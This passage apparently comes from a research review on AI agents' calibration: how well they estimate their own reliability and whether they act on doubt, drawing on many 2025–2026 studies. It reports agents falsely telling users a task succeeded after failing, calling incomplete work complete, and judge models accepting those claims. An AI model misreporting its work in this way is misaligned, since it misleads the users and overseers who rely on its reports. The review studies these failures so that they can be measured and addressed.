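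Dorst also gives a general proof, based on a 1997 result by the economist Dov Samet. It shows that anyone who knows they ought to follow the averaging rule must be certain that a rational person in their position would have no doubt about being rational. The rule therefore leaves no room for the self-doubt it was meant to handle. Dorst rejects the rule because he thinks such doubt is often rational, for instance when an equally able colleague with the same evidence reaches a different conclusion.

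Sliwa and Horowitz also accept a mismatch between a person's confidence and the confidence he expects he should have. In their example, Anton is 60% sure of dose B, but thinks there is a 40% chance that he misread the data, in which case he should be only 40% sure. The confidence he expects he should have is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52%, yet they hold that he should stay at 60%.

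None of this counts against re-calibration, which matches a person's confidence to how often they are right without using their opinions about what is rational. Dorst also does not defend extreme mismatches, such as being sure that it will rain while being sure that one's evidence points the other way. These still seem irrational, but explaining why requires a principle other than the averaging rule.

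### Acting cautiously without changing one's mind

An agent with a bad record might try to keep its belief at 0.995 and act more carefully. González de Prado's *Dispossessing Defeat* argues that self-doubt can stop a person from competently relying on their original reasons. The paper may seem to support the agent's approach because it also argues that those reasons stay as strong as before and that self-doubt calls for a "cautious attitude". In the main example, Jane correctly works out that she owes her friend Olga $55, then learns that she has taken a pill that probably impairs her arithmetic. Her premises still entail the answer, but she can no longer competently rely on them. Part of being competent is knowing when not to try, and González de Prado compares someone in Jane's position to a basketball player who shoots accurately but takes every shot, including those that a defender is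 likely to block.

But caution in this account means withholding belief. Jane stops believing that she owes $55, so the account doesn't describe someone who remains sure but acts carefully.

On the expected-value view, the agent can't justify checking while it remains 99.5% sure, because deleting is then worth a quarter of a point more than checking. Sliwa and Horowitz see a similar link between belief and action. They imagine Anton admitting that his confidence is probably irrational, keeping it anyway, and then saying, "But B is right, so who cares if I'm rational? Fetch me that syringe!" The response is absurd, but it is hard to see why someone who really was that sure of the dose should hesitate to give it.

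With Hill's nested sets, the agent could keep 0.995 as its best estimate but widen the range around it, which would make it check when the stakes are high. This is reasonable if the agent has learned only that something may have impaired its judgement, not how. But a long record of being right 90% of the time gives it a better estimate than 0.995, so it should replace its original estimate.

The difference matters when others rely on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent can't reach the backup disk, so it leaves the files alone and hands the task to a second agent that can. If the first agent reports that it is 90% sure the backup exists, the second will check the disk before deleting the originals, but if it reports 99.5% and the second trusts that figure, the second will delete them without checking the disk.

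## Whether AI agents can estimate their own reliability

Every view of the standard except the first depends on the agent's ability to judge its own state. In each of these views, what the agent should do depends on its estimate of how likely it is to be right, so a poor estimate leads to bad guidance.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents' estimates of their own reliability in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to real software projects, usually across several files. For each attempt, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, first from the task and the existing code alone, then at three points during the work, and finally after reading the finished patch.

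| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident. The forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the later reviews did, although the reviewer had more information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but they are all in the same direction. A reviewer may become more confident simply because a finished patch looks sensible. On a task about dark mode in the qutebrowser web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a setting without an outside reference. After reading a plausible patch,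 which in fact failed, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%.

Forecasts usually fell during the work, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was too pessimistic. The drop was slightly larger on tasks that Claude went on to solve, so stopping runs when confidence fell would not have helped.

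Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered the average forecasts by 13 to 15 points. GPT's forecasts fell by the same amount on good and bad patches, and a simple statistical rescaling of its ordinary forecasts would have calibrated them far better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell more on the patches that failed, which suggests that these reviewers found real faults, though the sample is too small to be sure. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

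In this design, a separate agent reviews the work. Favouritism towards its own model doesn't explain its overconfidence, however. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and both were overconfident about all the patches. Kaddour and colleagues add that concurrent work by Barkan, Black and Sourbut also found overconfidence in every model asked to predict its own success at coding.

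### From one step to a whole task

An agent might try to improve its estimate by judging each step separately and combining the results, but it would also have to know how the failures are related. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each of which works 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the steps fail independently. It is 95% if they always fail together, and 50% if no two ever fail in the same run, since each step then spoils a different 5% of runs.

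For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relation:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 95% chance of working, the chance that both work is 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For longer tasks, even knowing the correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough to calculate the chance that all of them work. The probabilities that can safely be multiplied are conditional, such as the chance that step 7 works given that steps 1 to 6 all did. An agent's confidence in step 7 is often not this probability, because the agent doesn't know whether the earlier steps worked.

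Lin and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. An agent running Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps, and a built-in planner identified errors, meaning steps that moved the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps, which assumes that errors are independent, predicted that 49% of episodes would get through those steps without an error. The actual figure was 62%, because the errors clustered.

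Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can overestimate the chance that a whole chain of answers is correct, because overconfidence compounds. When models answered chains of four unrelated questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

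The researchers also asked the ALFWorld agent at each step to estimate its chance of finishing the whole task. It was 12 points too pessimistic over the first ten steps and 42 points too optimistic over the last ten, from step 41 on. This seems to conflict with the coding agents' loss of confidence, but the two results cover different sets of runs. Kaddour and colleagues followed every run to its three-quarter mark, whereas only long ALFWorld episodes reach step 41, and long episodes are the most likely to fail. The agent didn't lower its forecast enough to allow for that. A forecast based only on the step number beat the agent's stated confidence on calibration, Brier score and AUROC.

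Averaging over a run can hide this drift. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, Qwen2.5-32B was 10 points too pessimistic early in a run and 29 points too optimistic late in it. Recalibrating all the steps together cut its overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely reduced the overconfidence late in the run, when a supervisor most needs a warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, 72% against 66%, but its calibration error was twice as large.

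### Worse than chance on airline bookings

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested three sources of confidence on five models: the probabilities of the tokens the agent produced, the model's own assessment of the finished run, and agreement between repeated runs. The tasks required several rounds of conversation and tool use. Three of the four task sets came from τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company.

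On the airline tasks, averaging sequence probabilities over the conversation did about as well as chance or worse for every model. Across all tasks, 91 of 240 combinations of model, task set and token-probability measure had an AUROC below 0.5. Combining the turns differently could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23.

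Self-assessment was more consistent but also did poorly on the airline tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan asked each model whether its run had succeeded and took the probability it gave to the word "True". The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on a set of general tool-use tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. The exact airline figures are unreliable because there were only 50 tasks.

A second group, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), found the same problem with a larger model in *From Sequence to Structure*. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks, and stated confidence had one of 0.485. At 0.205, a failed run gets a higher confidence score than a successful one about four times out of five. Length may be part of the reason, because sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens and so falls as a message gets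 longer. Completing a booking may take a longer message than wrongly refusing one. An operator could reverse such a signal, but only after discovering that it was backwards for that model and those tasks. In the group's main experiment, which covered τ²-bench more broadly, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model.

### Reading the whole trajectory

Newer methods learn from the whole run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from the token probabilities in each run, including how confidence changed between steps, how erratic it was within a step, and what it was at the start and end. They used runs with known outcomes to fit a linear model that turns these features into a probability of success. The table compares a sparser version of the model, which drops unhelpful features, with two ordinary signals on short factual questions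 (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Signal | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | HLE: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| Model fitted to the whole trajectory | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

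The improvement on HLE is mostly in calibration. ECE falls by 95%, while AUROC rises by only 0.03. This would happen if the fitted model had mainly learned that the agent was usually wrong on this exam, and little about which answers were wrong. An operator could use the model's estimates to decide not to trust the agent with such questions, but not to choose which answers to check.

Ma, Cao and colleagues built a method that links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, such as a retry to the error that prompted it, and passes uncertainty along the links. For Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the average AUROC over three benchmarks to 0.656, from 0.608 for the best earlier method. At 0.656, the method still rates a successful run as less reliable than a failed one about a third of the time.

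### Reporting success after failing

Most users read an agent's final message, which often says the job is done, and don't ask for the probability that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the actual outcomes of 9,876 τ²-bench runs by models from eight families. In one example, an agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database records neither action.

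Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false claim of success. The share was close to half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the difference, though telecoms tasks differ in other ways too. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

An agent that falsely reports success may believe its report, or it may be covering up a failure it knows about. Advani's closer analysis suggests that the agents failed to check whether their actions had worked. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain an argument that the action should have worked, followed by a claim that it had. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, agents that falsely reported success had often read a lot of data without changing any of it.

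Other models were poor at catching these reports. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as accurate. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83. If a reviewer could check only one run in ten, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

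*Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) found the same habit in agents that build on their own code over many steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report called the work complete and named no shortcoming. Agents gave the same clean report on 73% of the steps that passed, so a clean report should raise a reader's estimate of the odds of success by a factor of only about 1.4. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model exceeded 37%.

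Work can also look finished in every respect that the agent inspects and still be wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) counts a "silent failure" in computer-aided design when an agent reports completion and produces a valid solid shape that fails a check, such as one on its dimensions. Agents can make similar mistakes when a tool confirms that it saved an entry, because the confirmation doesn't show whether the entry is right. In Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, agents filled in grids such as weekly plans by looking up each entry. They declared 1,074 grids finished, and 393 of these contained a wrong entry that a tool had correctly confirmed as saved.

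The same researchers tested how a false receipt affects later work. They paused AppWorld runs just after a database change, either kept the change or undid it, and left a receipt reporting either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the runs.

| State of the database | Tasks completed after a success receipt | Tasks completed after a failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in place | 49% | 38% |
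| Change undone | 28% | 45% |

The models did better with the true receipt in both rows, so they relied on it more than on their own inspection of the database. Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches deliberately. In the original runs, all 72 successful changes had really taken effect.

### Search results and running code

Using a tool changes how confident a model is, and whether its confidence rises or falls may depend on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as code interpreters. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

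| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, with instructions only | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues think that search results are noisy and make the model overconfident, while running code gives definite feedback. A search nearly always returns something that seems to support an answer, whereas a program can crash or print a number that doesn't fit.

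The comparison covers only one small model, and the tool changes together with the subject, so part of the difference could come from comparing trivia with mathematics. Even with Python, the model wasn't well calibrated, since it was still almost 90% confident in wrong answers. But the distinction fits the backup case. Finding the line "backup completed" in a file is like reading a search result, and comparing the copied files with the originals is like running the code.

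### Running the task again

Another way to estimate reliability is to run the agent several times and see whether it does the same thing each time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right on 82% to 87% of questions, depending on the model. When it followed four or more, it was right on 41% to 65%.

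Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both disagreement and errors, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. Agreement was still a better practical warning sign than stated confidence. On a shared set of 100 questions, agreement had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74 for three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Answering only when three runs agreed raised those models' accuracy from between 74% and 82% to about 88%, but left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained almost nothing from this rule.

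The method's main limit is that the runs repeated one another's mistakes, so taking a majority vote instead of abstaining improved accuracy by two points at most. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these consistent errors were scoring faults, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had an ampersand, but most of those Mehta examined on hard questions were real.

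A more recent method compares what the agent does each time it reaches the same situation, even at different steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, tested it on GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B with ten runs per task. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.811 across three benchmarks. Asking the model to judge each run and state its confidence reached 0.769, much better than in Mehta's experiment, though both the tasks and the models differed. Both signals were weakest on WebShop, a simulated online shop where every run follows much the same path of searching, clicking and buying. Agents failed some tasks there in all ten runs while behaving very consistently.

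Agreement between repeated runs shows how much chance affects what an agent does, but it can't reveal an error that all the runs share. Ten copies of an agent that read the same false note about a backup may all delete the originals. An agent also can't normally delete the same files ten times to check its consistency, so it has to practise in a copy of the environment or resample only its next action. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled the next action on airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini and got an AUROC of at most 0.588. Full repeated runs had been the best signal on those tasks for four of their five models, with a top AUROC of 0.868.

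### What a model's hedging words reflect

A model that gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly is in some sense uncertain, even if it tells the user otherwise. Yona and colleagues call a model's language faithful if it matches this uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again and "I'm not sure" means it might well give a conflicting one. They judge current models to be poor at this, but note that reasoning models express their confidence better and that prompting and fine-tuning have shown promise.

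Numerical confidence estimates have a similar problem. In Mehta's experiment, models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with how consistently they behaved, and combining the two predicted failure no better than consistency alone. The models' behaviour contained information about their reliability that was mostly missing from their stated confidence.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful language is a more realistic goal than knowing which answers are true, because a model only has to report its own uncertainty. Adding "I think" to every sentence wouldn't achieve this, since the reader couldn't tell a guess from a firm answer. With faithful hedging, users could tell when an agent was unsure. But an agent that makes the same mistake every time would still say it was confident, and by this definition its report would be faithful.

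## Whether AI agents act on their doubt

An agent could estimate its reliability perfectly and then ignore the estimate. To act in proportion to its doubt, it has to hold back on the cases it is least sure of, and do so more often when a mistake would do more harm. Researchers disagree about how far language models do this. Most experiments use questions that a model can answer or decline, because the best choice is then easy to calculate.

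### Raising the penalty for errors

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, by Wang and colleagues, presents a test called RiskEval. Ten models, mostly small ones released in 2025, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Wang and colleagues told the models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. By the threshold rule, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

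The models kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also stayed the same, but it should have, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true.

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold. The table gives the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. To make scores at different penalties comparable, the researchers divided each score by 1 plus the penalty, so −0.69 at a penalty of 10 means losing about 7.6 points per question.

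| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted its own confidence | Actual score | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

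The threshold raised the scores of all ten models on this exam. All ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Overconfidence caused much of the loss. GPT-4.1-mini was 91% confident on average but got most questions wrong. Its actual score was −0.85, but by its own estimates, answering when it should have abstained lost it only 0.06 on this scale, because 91% is close to the threshold. GPT-5-nano was much less confident, and its own estimates accounted for 0.37 of the 0.69 it lost. A model's belief-action gap includes only the loss that its own beliefs predict, so GPT-5-nano had the larger gap even though GPT-4.1-mini lost more points.

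The prompt may have encouraged answering, because it asked for "your best answer" and left models to work out the threshold from the penalty. But they behaved almost the same way when a second version told them to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models had at least abstained more as the penalty rose, though still too rarely.

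### Official-looking evidence

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested twelve frontier models on questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Each model played an analyst's assistant and could give the client a prediction with a probability, search the web, or say that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any prediction as a commitment.

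The models committed in 6.5% of cases when given only the question. Adding two past prices raised this to 14.8%, and adding a full panel of technical indicators raised it to 54.0%. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. When the panel belonged to a different company, they committed in only 3.5% of cases.

The models committed more often with a full panel than with a short one, even when the full panel's figures came from the wrong date. In a further experiment on 24 events, they committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced six of the indicators with values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every figure on the panel came from another date.

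The models could read the panel. When Aggarwal asked questions that the panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they made one error in 859 answers. They could also recognise an unpredictable question. Telling them to classify the question as knowable or not before acting cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

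The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Short panel | Full panel | Six indicators from the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus, two Grok models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two OpenAI models, Gemma | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% |

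Three Claude models therefore account for most of the effect. The zero for Qwen3.7-plus is weak evidence, because three quarters of its replies were unreadable and Aggarwal counted those as not committing. The models' ranking also changed with the questions. On a second set covering cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Opus committed in 86.1% of cases with the fullest panel and Haiku in none.

In that second set, the panel raised commitment from 9.4% to 34.7% on cryptocurrency, from 4.2% to 36.8% on sport, and from 9.1% to 55.7% on weather. The weather result is the least reliable, as Aggarwal acknowledges. The question was whether it would rain ten days later, and the panel included a rain probability from forecasting models, which have some skill even that far ahead, so a model that saw "24%" in the panel and gave that as its answer may have been behaving correctly.

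A similar doubt applies to the 54.0% commitment rate with the full panel. Aggarwal's definition counts telling a client there is a 53% chance of a rise as a commitment, even though that prediction expresses almost no confidence. If a commitment requires a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate falls to 7.5%. The prompt also attached no penalty to a wrong prediction. The predictions were still less accurate than always answering "50%", with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250 (lower is better). The panel clearly changed which option the models chose, but most of their predictions were too hedged to count as bold action.

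Researchers could also remove an agent's doubt to test whether it explains the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent attacks a target during a security test, and researchers repeat the test after telling it that the target is real. If it attacks as often as before, doubt about whether the target was real can't easily explain its behaviour, unless it didn't believe them.

### Confidence that drives abstention

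Other experiments found that doubt does affect what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence before giving them the option to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. They measured its internal confidence by recalibrating the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

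GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident. A 10-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The difficulty of the question predicted its choices far less well than its confidence did. Abstaining raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered only to 69.1%, which can happen when a model's confidence is a poor predictor of whether its answers are correct.

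To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question. They calculated the average difference in activations between questions on which the model was more confident and those on which it was less confident, then added or subtracted this difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it.

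The intervention may have affected the decision directly, as well as confidence. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so raising it makes abstention less likely almost by definition. They estimate that shifts in these probabilities explain about two thirds of the effect, but Gemma always chose the most probable option, so the estimate mostly repeats the finding that Gemma abstained less. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the researchers measured the model's confidence before it could abstain, but that result is a correlation.

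They also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%. All four models they analysed abstained more as the level rose, but not always by the right amount. If C is GPT-4o's confidence in percent, the stated level at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × C − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this is 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer at any stated level below 80%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious.

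The experiment favoured models that abstain readily. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma rarely abstained under the original threshold prompt, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. These choices make sense for studying how abstention works, but because of them the results can't show how often models abstain in ordinary use.

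### A dollar a contract

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models decide whether to start a task. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for a Python task that paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it had accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting everything and declining everything would both earn nothing on average. They ran 512 sequences of offers.

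Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures, but its decisions were consistent given those estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by the model's profit so far, and in each group they looked for a confidence level above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

Barkan and colleagues' test of rationality is weak. With $1 at stake either way, a model that only maximised its expected profit would accept whenever its chance of success was above 50%. They instead fitted the threshold to each model's choices and interpreted a high one as risk aversion. A model that accepted only above 70%, for example, would be treating a $1 loss as 2.3 times as bad as a $1 gain is good (0.7/0.3). They also checked that each model's implied utility increased with its profit, but any threshold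 between 0 and 100% guarantees that. So they showed that the models' decisions followed their stated confidence, but not that the models used the right threshold.

Some models learned from losing money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve, so it gained mainly by declining more. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since a small drop in confidence can push many tasks below a high threshold for acceptance. The failures may also have made the model more cautious directly, rather than by lowering its stated confidence.

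In a separate experiment, models predicted whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, though most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The last experiment tested ten models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, the researchers asked the model to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. Even an agent that faithfully followed such estimates when deciding whether to continue would often persist with failing work.

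### What stated confidence reports

In the contract experiment, the model gave its estimate and its decision in the same line, so it could easily have made them agree. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) collected the two separately. Eight models first answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of a later chance to withdraw their answers. Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

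The models' stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Internal confidence, taken from the models' output probabilities, showed no reliable difference between the two. Every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones on every set of questions, but the differences were often small.

Stated confidence could predict a model's choices better than it predicts correctness even if it were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model stands by every answer it rates above 70% and withdraws the rest, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, but no realistic estimate predicts correctness perfectly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that internal confidence could explain and tested the remainder in the four models that answered without extended reasoning. The remainder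 still predicted withdrawal (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

This suggests that a model's reported confidence partly reflects its readiness to stand by an answer. Activations in Gemma 4 31B support this. A simple classifier, trained on activations from immediately after the model answered and before it was told that it could withdraw, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later withdraw its answer. A similar classifier for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66.

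The argument depends on output probabilities being a good measure of the model's evidence for its answer. They are a less suitable measure for reasoning models, which spread their uncertainty over a long chain of text. In four of the seven comparisons available for these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than output probabilities did. The overall gap was just as large in reasoning models, but its cause is harder to identify.

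If Kumaran is right, the models in Barkan and colleagues' study may accept a contract and state a high chance of success for the same underlying reason, without having judged their chances and then acted on that judgment. An operator could then use the stated chance to predict what an agent is about to do, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to let the agent do it.

### Splitting the loss in two

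Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how much value an agent loses by acting against its beliefs. Let V(s, a) be the value of action a if the true state is s, and let E be an average over the possible states, weighted by the agent's beliefs. Then

belief-action gap = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen action)]

value of perfect information = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

When the two are added, maxₐ E[V(s, a)] cancels out and leaves the expected regret.

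They applied this to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a maze drawn as text. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated its beliefs by training classifiers on its activations, and estimated the value it placed on each position from the moves it made. They compared the move it made after reasoning with one they forced it to make before it had written anything. The table covers all 3,194 decisions and the 762 in positions the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

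| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen positions, before | Unseen positions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning reduced the gap between the agent's beliefs and its moves by about two fifths, but the beliefs became vaguer, which offset part of the improvement. In unseen positions, total regret hardly fell.

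These figures depend heavily on the estimates behind them. The model of the agent's values predicted only 29% of its moves before the agent reasoned and 45% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from misjudging the agent's values. The agent could also see the whole maze, so much of its supposed uncertainty may come from the classifiers, which identified its exact position only 13% of the time after it had reasoned.

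Other results from the same study don't rely on those estimates of value. The researchers tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned and asked it factual questions about the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The text of its reasoning did strongly influence its choice of move. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move every time if its preference for its first choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if that preference was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only about one time in ten.

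### Games with hidden information

Games with hidden information are better suited to studying doubt than a maze the agent can see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open models on repeated two-player games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player must hide that they don't know a secret word. They trained classifiers to read the models' beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' activations. In four of five comparisons, the classifiers' readings were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked.

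The models made poor use of this information. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Writing the beliefs into the prompt gave them more influence on the models' actions but didn't consistently raise payoffs. This was partly because the models preferred actions labelled with particular letters, such as A over B. In the repeated games, the models could also reply only with a letter, so they couldn't work out the best action in writing. A classifier may also extract information from a model's activations that the model doesn't treat as a belief.

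*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins. On each turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, but only one was. Four other configurations, covering three models, were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each made only 8 to 24 of them.

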